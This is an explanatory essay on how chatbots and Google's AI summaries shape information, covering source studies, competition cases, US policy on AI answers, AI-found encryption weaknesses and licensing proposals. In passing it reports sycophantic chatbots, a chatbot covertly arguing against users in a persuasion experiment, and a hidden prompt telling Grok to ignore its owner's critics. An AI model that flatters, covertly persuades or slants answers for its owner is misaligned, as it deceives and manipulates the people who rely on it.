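Musk's wish for a chatbot that shares his views has precedents among newspaper owners, who have long used their papers to promote causes. Most people accept this as part of a free press. Lord Beaverbrook told a British royal commission in the 1940s that he ran the *Daily Express* to make propaganda. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz studied British newspapers that switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, including the *Sun*, and estimated that the switch persuaded between 10 and 25 per cent of their readers to vote Labour.

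Every other developer also makes choices about its model's values. "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences," the computer scientist Jeremy Blackburn told Czopek. Google once directed Gemini to prioritise diversity, and the model produced images of racially diverse Nazis. GPT's choice of Democrats in the Convovo test is harder for users to discover than Musk's opinions, which he posts on X every day. If xAI had published the rules behind Grok's politics and kept to them, the comparison with a newspaper would be a strong defence.

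The comparison with a newspaper is weaker for changes that xAI did not announce. A newspaper prints the same edition for every reader, so rivals and critics can quote it, and most readers know its politics when they buy it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person and presents it as a reply to a factual question. Newspapers also have editors and reporters who can object, resign or talk to a rival when the owner interferes. By xAI's account, a single employee changed Grok's political answers in February 2025 without asking anyone, and in May someone again bypassed its review process for changes.

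Users' best protection is probably that they can leave. Grok has far fewer users than ChatGPT, its main rivals are free to try, and nobody has a legal monopoly like the one the Stationers' Company held. Slant may also be bad for business, since participants in the study Harrison describes trusted answers more when they saw them as neutral. But users have no reason to leave over a slant they like, and the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers towards the user's own party.

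## Google's AI answers and the sources they draw on

The AI summaries above Google's search results affect which websites more than 2.5 billion people read. Elon Musk has told the public what he wants Grok to say, but Google has announced no such aims for its summaries. A website can drop out of AI answers because an engineer changed a search setting or a contract ended, even if nobody wanted to suppress it.

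### From an index to a summary

Google uses programs called crawlers to copy web pages into an index, a searchable record of much of the web. When someone types a question, Google ranks the pages in the index and judges whether a summary would help. If so, a version of its Gemini model writes a short answer from selected pages and attaches links to them. Google does not publish the rules for any of these choices, so outsiders have to infer them from the results.

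For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches from a computer in Virginia in March and April 2026. An AI summary appeared for 13.7 per cent of all the searches and for 64.7 per cent of those phrased as questions. Summaries were much rarer on politically sensitive topics. Google says it holds them back on sensitive or fast-changing subjects. Withholding a summary is a mild kind of refusal, since the user still gets the ordinary list of links.

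Almost 30 per cent of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Google therefore selects sources for its summaries separately from the ranking that users can see. Xu and colleagues found the cited websites more credible on average than those on the first page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) suggests the opposite for medical questions: commercial health publishers appeared more often in the summaries' citations than in ordinary results, and universities and government health services appeared less often. The two studies used different questions and different measures of quality, so both findings could be correct.

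Xu and colleagues also broke the summaries into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The sources conflicted with 4.1 per cent of the claims and did not address another 7 per cent. The 7 per cent figure may be too high, because the researchers' software could not always retrieve a page's full text. Summaries based on better sources were not noticeably more faithful to those sources.

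### Few clicks onward

Few readers would notice such errors, because few open the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) examined a month of browsing data from 900 US adults and found that they clicked a cited source on about 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. A 2025 Pew study, described by 陳 (2026) in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*, found that people clicked an ordinary result 8 per cent of the time when a summary appeared and 15 per cent of the time when none did.

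That comparison could be misleading, because summaries appear mostly for simple questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment on about 1,000 users over two weeks. Summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33 per cent. Users who saw summaries were no more satisfied with their searches.

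*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles as Google introduced the summaries, and estimated that visits to English-language articles fell by about 15 per cent. The true effect of seeing a summary may be larger, because many of the searches in the data did not produce one. Reddit, a discussion site, gained activity after the summaries arrived, while the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90 per cent of its traffic. In a 2025 survey of large publishers by their trade association, Digital Content Next, the median publisher lost 10 per cent of its visits from Google in eight weeks.

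Ozturkcan (2026), in *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, argues that AI answers cause harm when three conditions hold together: the answer does not prominently show its sources, it replaces the original authors in readers' attention, and the platform's rules give those authors neither a return nor a way to object. Google's summaries show links, so they arguably do not meet the first condition. But only 1 per cent of readers open those links, so they do little to address the concern behind that condition.

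### Which websites the answers cite

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. The table compares Google's ordinary results, its AI summaries, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with web search on.

| | Ordinary Google results | Google AI summaries | GPT-4o mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of sources | 9–10 | 7 | 3 |
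| Questions for which Wikipedia appeared | 81% | 28% | 49% |
| Citations to social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Citations to encyclopedias and reference works | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| Citations to news outlets | about 2% | about 2% | 7.2% |

Wikipedia's share for the AI summaries is low partly because Google produced a summary for only 58 per cent of the questions. The lists of the 100 most-cited websites for Google's two products overlapped by 68 per cent, but each overlapped with GPT-4o mini's list by only about a quarter. People who put the same question to different companies' systems may therefore get answers based on largely different websites. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may cite different websites.

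A citation also does not show how much a source contributed. Huang and colleagues found that the answers used more content from Wikipedia, and much less from social media posts, than each source's share of citations would predict. Google's summaries contained 60 per cent fewer words of doubt, such as "maybe", than answers GPT-4o mini wrote without searching. Huang and colleagues conclude that confident wording survived, but their count of words expressing certainty also fell by about half, so the summaries are perhaps better described as flat than overconfident.

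Citations are concentrated too. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every website gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single website gets almost all of them. Across ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity it was 0.68. ChatGPT's citations were the most concentrated and Copilot's the least. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit of the same four systems in which a detector classed about 16 per cent of the sources as AI-generated, though such detectors make mistakes.

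### Reddit's disappearance from ChatGPT

Klonick and DiResta (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, use the phrase *Invisible Source Skew* for changes in AI answers that come from routine product decisions. Their main example is Reddit. According to Promptwatch, a company that tracks citations in AI answers, Reddit supplied an average of 3.83 per cent of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026. On 8 August ChatGPT changed how it turns a question into web searches, and Reddit's share began to fall. From 14 to 17 August it averaged 0.52 per cent, a drop of 86 per cent. OpenAI has not explained the change, and the timing alone does not prove that the new search method caused the drop.

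Reddit's share had dropped similarly in September 2025, from about 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. Analysts noticed that Google had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, which left them with the top 10 or 20. If ChatGPT's searches relied on such tools, it would no longer have found a Reddit discussion that Google ranked fortieth. The analytics company Semrush doubted that this could explain the whole fall and suggested that OpenAI had also reduced its reliance on sources it had cited heavily. If the first explanation is even partly right, a technical change at Google removed Reddit from many of a competitor's answers.

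Both companies had deals to pay Reddit for the use of its content, each reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million. These deals did not guarantee that ChatGPT would keep citing Reddit. The fall in citations does not mean that Reddit's influence ended, because a model trained on its discussions can repeat information from them without naming the site.

Conversely, AI answers can keep citing a neglected source. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, appears not to have updated an article since 24 April 2026, and that more than 13,000 suggested corrections were awaiting review in August. One analysis still found about 356,000 citations to it in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and in Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search. Readers of those answers have no sign that Grokipedia's articles are apparently no longer being corrected.

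Content deals favour publishers that are already large. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes confidential contracts with well-known publishers, a newer group of companies that sell access on behalf of others, and many local, minority-language and specialist outlets with no deals. Publishers with direct deals at first received more clicks from AI systems than those without. By the end of 2025 this advantage had almost vanished, as the click-through rate from AI systems fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

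If a publisher blocks every AI company that does not pay, its reporting may reach one chatbot's users but not another's. Those who miss it would have no way to tell whether it was blocked or no one had reported on the subject. Few AI companies disclose the terms of their content deals.

### Whether the answers are narrower

These cases show that AI answers can lose a source. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested whether they also contain a smaller range of information by comparing 27 models with an ordinary Google search. They used 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, from democracy to the Berlin Wall. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning.

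The researchers then calculated the Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use to count species. If *p* is the share of all claims that belong to a given group, the formula is:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The result is an effective number of different claims. A model that makes four claims equally often has a diversity of 4. If one claim makes up 85 per cent of its output and the other three 5 per cent each, its diversity is only about 1.8, because a reader will usually see the same claim. Wright and colleagues also adjusted the samples so that a model with many rare claims would not look less diverse than it was.

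The top 40 Google results for each topic had an average diversity score of 3,110. GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7 per cent more diverse. The gap is probably larger, since 40 pages captured only part of what a search could find.

The same study found that diversity rose with newer versions in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen. It also rose by about 70 per cent on average when models worked from search results, as Google's summaries do. Large models were less diverse than small ones, perhaps because they memorise common phrasings better. For five of eight countries tested, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia more than the Wikipedia in the local language.

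The researchers chose most of the topics by hand and built their own retrieval system, so the figures do not describe Google's summaries or ChatGPT as people use them. The measure also counts false claims as adding to diversity. Almost nobody reads 40 search results, and a person who reads one AI answer may see more distinct claims than someone who opens one web page, even if the public as a whole sees fewer.

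Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) show the effect on the whole public more clearly in a smaller test, reported in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*. They repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named about 6 per cent of those on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Each answer was correct, so a student who wanted one proof lost nothing, but if millions of students ask, nearly all of them will learn the same proof. Asking explicitly for alternatives recovered some of the variety, but not all.

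### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

Some writers think a degree of narrowing would be good for politics. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes media that make people's pictures of the world diverge from media that make them converge. Printing made them diverge, partly because readers could compare texts and see contradictions. Social media did the same by giving each user a different feed. He argues that chatbots should have the opposite effect because they learn from similar text and answer most people in much the same way. After an immigration agent shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had tried to run him over. Grok said she had not, which displeased many of Musk's followers, and Matthews reports that rival chatbots gave similar answers.

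*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes a related claim by the philosopher Dan Williams, who calls chatbots "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media had moved it to the public. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) adds a commercial reason: developers earn money from professionals who need accurate answers, such as lawyers and bankers, whereas social media companies earn it by holding people's attention. Williams builds on Matthews's argument, according to the news site Hvylya, and Kotran acknowledges both men, so the three arguments are not independent.

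John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to measure the effect in March 2026. In Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, every chatbot he tested moved people away from extreme positions. Grok pulled them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. However, the "people" were also AI models, which he had told to hold opinions taken from a large American survey. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains how Burn-Murdoch calculated each simulated person's opinion after a conversation:

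new opinion = 0.8 × (old opinion) + 0.2 × (chatbot's opinion)

On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), if users give a chatbot's opinion a 20 per cent weight, a chatbot at −2 moves a user at +10 to 7.6 and a user at −10 to −8.4. Any chatbot whose own position is not extreme will move users at either extreme towards the middle in this calculation. The test therefore shows that the leading chatbots take fairly moderate positions, but it assumes that people will follow them. The 20 per cent weight came from the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who had mostly instructed their chatbots to persuade.

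Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. The accusation is unfair because Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held when the chatbots knew a user's politics. But simulated conversations may not reproduce the flattery that builds up over months, which Matthews considers the greatest threat to his own theory.

Experiments with people give mixed results. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) reports a study in which 2,500 people consulted an AI while writing about subjects such as the death penalty. They moved towards its position even when the researchers had warned them that it was biased. Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) describes a study in which people who read accurate AI summaries of historical events came away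 with slightly different political opinions. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, the average shifted from moderate to somewhat liberal, towards the model's own slant.

The most realistic test, Velez and Nikolovski's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), also showed the smallest effect. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their political views hardly changed. One likely reason is that people seldom discuss such policies with a chatbot. The experiment covered only one policy per person, but it is evidence against large effects of either kind, whether the moderation that Burn-Murdoch hopes for or the manipulation that an owner might attempt.

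Matthews's example of a medium that brought opinions together is American television news in the 1960s, when three networks reached 90 per cent of the sets in use at dinner time. They gave the country a shared set of facts, but relied heavily on official sources. In 1961 CBS dismissed its correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in support of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. A chatbot that defers to experts will likewise repeat their mistakes to all its users at once.

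### Why rivals and publishers need Google

A language model has no information about events after its training ended, so a chatbot has to search the web to answer questions about the news. Developers call this grounding. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results for grounding, and Google refused, according to a US court's ruling on Google's search monopoly. *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, explains that the refusal matters because Google receives nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined and learns from what users click. Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect the click data that Google gathers in 13 months.

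As evidence, the article reports that in October 2025 its author asked three chatbots about the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk the month before. Gemini's answer included the killing, but ChatGPT and Claude answered as if he were alive. This is weak support for the argument, because the killing was front-page news that any search engine would have found. The two chatbots probably failed because they did not search. An advantage from Google's index would matter more for obscure or very recent subjects. It would also spread Google's judgements of websites, since a site that Google ranks low would be hard to find both in Google's results and in any chatbot that depended on them.

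Publishers need Google for traffic. Until 2026, a publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of the AI summaries also had to leave Google's search results and lose most of its visitors. If it stayed, it supplied material for the summaries that were reducing its traffic. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in 2025 after losing more than a third of its traffic. Google replied that the summaries make people search more and so help them discover new sites. A publisher that withholds its articles on its own gains little, because Google can usually summarise another outlet's report of the same event.

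### The competition cases

Britain has dealt with this choice most directly. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their material out of AI summaries without losing their place in ordinary search. According to 陳, publishers may also refuse to let Google use their material for fine-tuning, the further training that adjusts a finished model, and Google must clearly name and link to its sources. Google has nine months to comply and must publish a report every six months. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. MediaPost's *Google Gives U.K. Publishers A Way To Opt Out Of AI Search* (2026) notes that the CMA expects them to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals. In September the CMA proposed making it easier to choose another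 search provider on Android phones and in the Chrome browser (CMA, 2026). It published the responses to its consultation on 26 October and has not yet made a final decision.

The European Commission is still investigating whether Google's use of publishers' material in AI answers breaks competition law. It sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether Google's new opt-out is useful to them, with answers due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishers' groups have since submitted evidence from the launch of the AI answers in France on 22 July. Fines could reach 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

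The Commission has already acted under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms. On 16 July it ordered Google to share search data with competitors and open its Android phone system to rival AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). A week later, it found that Google Search unlawfully ranks the company's own services, such as flight and hotel booking, above those of competitors (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026*, 2026). That decision could matter for AI answers if regulators come to treat AI summaries as another Google service placed above its competitors' services.

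Two US federal judges have found that Google broke the law to keep its monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology. The Stationers' Company had its monopoly from the Crown, so no English court could have found the same of it. Neither judge broke Google up. In 2025, the court in the search case barred exclusive contracts and told Google to share some search data with rivals, but rejected a remedy that would have helped publishers. In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined in September 2026 to order the sale of any Google business. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) calls both outcomes too weak. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, had supported the government in both cases.

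Google and the government have both appealed in the search case. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others that make it their default search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won by offering a better product. They jointly asked the court to hear arguments as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, Google has told the trial court that the Justice Department is demanding more than the judge intended in the 2025 order.

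## The United States: rules on model answers, withheld findings and proposals to license developers

British regulators have told Google how to treat publishers, but not what its AI answers should contain. American officials have taken more interest in the content of AI answers and in what AI companies publish about their discoveries. They have mostly bargained with the companies instead of giving orders. Some laboratories have gone further and asked Congress to let the government stop them from training or releasing a model.

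### Conditions on federal contracts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means the developer must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

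The order binds the government as a buyer of AI. *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The order does not restrict which chatbots OpenAI and xAI sell to the public.

The order defines neutrality using only left-wing examples of bias. Crowell & Moring's note to clients, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), quotes the order's ban on "ideological biases or social agendas", and the order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion. A model that slanted to the right would also break the general rule, but officials checking for bias have no right-wing examples to guide them.

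The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, turned the principles into contract terms that December. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to write them into their purchasing rules and to give employees a way to report answers that broke them. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to apply the requirement to all new orders of language models. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that companies could lose contracts if officials thought their models broke the rules.

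Employees can report an answer that annoys them, but they are unlikely to report one that leaves out something they have never heard of. A developer who wants to avoid complaints therefore has a reason to prefer bland answers to full ones.

It is unclear how far these conditions affect the public, and nobody has shown that a developer changed its public chatbot to suit the order. A developer can meet the conditions with a separate system prompt for government customers, much as xAI sold businesses a version of Grok without its political instructions. Changes made in post-training are harder to limit to government customers, because they alter the model that everyone uses, and a company may not want to maintain two. Government contracts can be large. Nine days before the order, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI,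 though the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

American law gives the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. An agency can require a neutral assistant for its staff, just as it can decide what goes into a training manual. But the Supreme Court held in 1996 that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish haulier's contract to punish him for criticising its commissioners. In 2013 it struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed what they said outside the work the government was paying for. By the same reasoning, the government probably could not lawfully refuse to buy from any company whose public chatbot criticised the president.

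### Demands from attorneys general

The day OMB issued its guidance, Trump signed another order that came closer to a command, directing the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". Officials enforcing such a policy would have to decide which outputs are truthful.

States had already begun to question particular answers. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after someone asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and three put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded internal records about how they select and suppress information. He wrote to Microsoft even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank anyone.

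Such a letter does not require a company to change anything, and consumer law has a proper role. If a developer advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly telling it to ignore critics of its owner, as xAI's prompt did in February 2025, an attorney general could expose the deception. But Bailey objected to an opinion about presidents, which no record could prove true or false.

An investigation can also silence people even if it ends without a penalty. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, from enforcing a demand for documents against Media Matters. The liberal group had reported that advertisements were appearing beside neo-Nazi posts on X, and the judges thought Paxton was probably retaliating. An AI company could also claim retaliation, but it would have to sue an official it may have other business with.

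### Prior restraint from Blackstone to *Near*

American judges took their suspicion of prior restraint from England, where the jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that the liberty of the press consisted in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". This had been the law since the 1662 Act expired in 1695. He thought a licenser would become "the arbitrary and infallible judge of all controverted points". But he saw nothing wrong with punishing writers after publication, so under his definition a writer could still be imprisoned for seditious libel.

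The Supreme Court made the rule against such restraints part of modern constitutional law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near helped publish the *Saturday Press*, a virulently antisemitic Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. A 1925 Minnesota law let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge closed Near's, and the law allowed him to resume publishing only if he satisfied the court that the new paper would be acceptable. Chief Justice Hughes called this arrangement "the essence of censorship" when the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. He said that officials who felt wronged could sue for libel.

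Justice Butler argued in dissent that the order was punishment rather than a prior restraint in Blackstone's sense, because Minnesota had no licenser and had acted only after Near had published nine issues. The majority looked instead at the order's effect on future issues. On that approach, an order telling a developer to remove a subject from its next model could be a prior restraint even if the government issued it because of the previous model's answers.

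Hughes allowed exceptions for obscenity and incitement to violence. He also wrote that in wartime the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of soldiers.

The Court later became suspicious of informal pressure too. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but one wholesaler withdrew the listed titles. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Court held that this was censorship in practice. An AI company that changed its chatbot after a threatening letter from the government could rely on that case if it were willing to challenge the pressure.

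### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

These protections cover speech, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answer is speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, considered the question in a case against Character.AI. A mother had sued the company after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

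A developer can argue that it resembles an editor, since it decides through post-training what its model will say and how. In 2024 the Supreme Court described a social network's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. But nobody at an AI developer chooses the words of a particular answer, and developers often cannot predict them. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI blamed a faulty update. It is awkward for a company to claim some of its model's answers as its own opinion and dismiss others as malfunctions.

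Users may have the better claim. In 1965 the Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist literature from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Americans had a right to receive the literature, whether or not the foreign publishers had rights of their own. If courts applied the same reasoning to chatbots, a law that removed a political subject from every model would violate users' rights. Courts could still hold a company liable when its product encourages a child to kill himself.

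If courts gave model answers no First Amendment protection, legislatures could regulate what a chatbot says about abortion or immigration much as they regulate food labels.

### The encryption findings

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, offers a modern counterpart to the troopships in Hughes's judgment. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with one of its models. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published a new quantum attack on some lattice-based schemes, a leading type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

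In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, so some users will see new refusals.

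Reports that the government also asked for a pause are disputed. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relayed a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked both companies to halt the work and to limit any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two days later the NSA disputed such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. In the joint statement, the companies defended continued testing, and the statement did not mention a request to pause. The consultation over disclosure is therefore certain, but the reports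 of a requested pause rest on unnamed sources.

The government's warnings were hard to interpret. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Bitcoin owners could not tell from the companies' joint statement whether the mathematics behind their signatures was among the weak kinds. Bitcoin's price rose after the statement was published and fell back the same afternoon.

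### Disclosure and research

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for secrecy about some findings but against slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award in 2012, accepts that researchers should disclose a dangerous weakness carefully, especially when defenders need time to replace the systems it affects. But people trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so less testing would leave everyone relying on weaker evidence. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can keep a mathematical discovery to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's health, though her argument does not depend on it.

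The facts partly support her. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too. But both companies had some of the most capable models, and a competitor may be months or years behind. Her argument is also weaker on the risk of theft than on independent discovery. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work, but China cannot steal results that researchers have not produced. Delay has some value if critical systems move to new encryption in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems by the first half of 2027.

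In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing a scientific article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author had pieced the explanation together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. The December findings are easier to keep secret because only the companies and some officials know them. The secrecy is also largely voluntary, so no publisher has a reason to challenge it in court.

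Companies already restrict some of their models' abilities in a similar way. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would at first limit its Astra model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This tiered access, which lets approved people use what the public cannot, resembles the reading licences that let Catholic physicians keep forbidden medical books. It has a similar drawback, because people with the right employer or reputation will find it easiest to get approval.

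The Church meant to protect readers from error, whereas a tester's licence protects other people from what a user might do with a working attack. That is a stronger reason for a restriction, and it disappears once the vulnerable systems are gone. But the Church printed a list of what it had forbidden, so a physician in Pisa knew which book to petition for. A university cryptographer today cannot ask for a paper whose subject is secret.

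### Proposals for permission to build

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, set out principles for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and measures to slow the most advanced development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports two stronger details, that a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither possible nor desirable.

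A power to block is close to model licensing, which requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a powerful model. But if officials did nothing, a developer facing only a power to block could go ahead, whereas a bookseller under press licensing could not lawfully print. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI came nearer to licensing when they proposed that laboratories prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence.

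David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape rules to suit themselves. He argued that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while small firms adapting many models for business customers cannot. In October he had attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, although Congress could raise it.

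### The Stationers' bargain again

Critics of licensing can argue that it would repeat the deal between the Crown and the Stationers' Company. This argument first requires a government that would rather deal with a few producers than many. Parliament admitted that preference about printers in 1662, and officials inspecting AI would also find five developers easier to watch than five hundred. However, Sacks, who advises the president, attacks the licensing proposals because they might reduce the number of developers.

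The established firms must also gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf favours regulation but does not want the leading companies to design it, and Noah (2026) takes the same position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*. Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt a leader badly, since a compulsory wait gives slower rivals time to catch up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a rule can hurt the leader and still hurt a newcomer more, so these sacrifices do not answer Sacks's point about fixed costs.

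The Crown also relied on the guild to help enforce the rules. American officials depend less on the companies. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models. But the government learned of the December weaknesses from the companies that found them.

Licensing matters to the public mainly because control over a model's release could influence the opinions it expresses. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model and needs an official's approval to release it has a strong incentive to avoid answers that might displease that official, including answers about the president, even if the official never asks for changes. The order on "woke AI" and the Missouri letters show that some officials do care about models' political answers. No American developer is known to have softened an answer to win approval for a model, but the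 United States has not yet had a formal licence that would create this incentive.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a seventeenth-century licenser judged a manuscript's opinions, while a safety evaluator would test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The model's answers on political questions such as taxes would not affect the result. Governments similarly approve medicines without controlling what doctors believe. Much of Amodei's outline concerns such testing and the speed of development. Advocates of safety rules also answer Sacks that small models can be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

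This reply works as long as the law regulates only capabilities. Some risks fall between the two categories. For example, a model's power to persuade voters is a capability, but testing it means deciding which arguments are manipulative. In China's security assessment, political loyalty already counts as safety.

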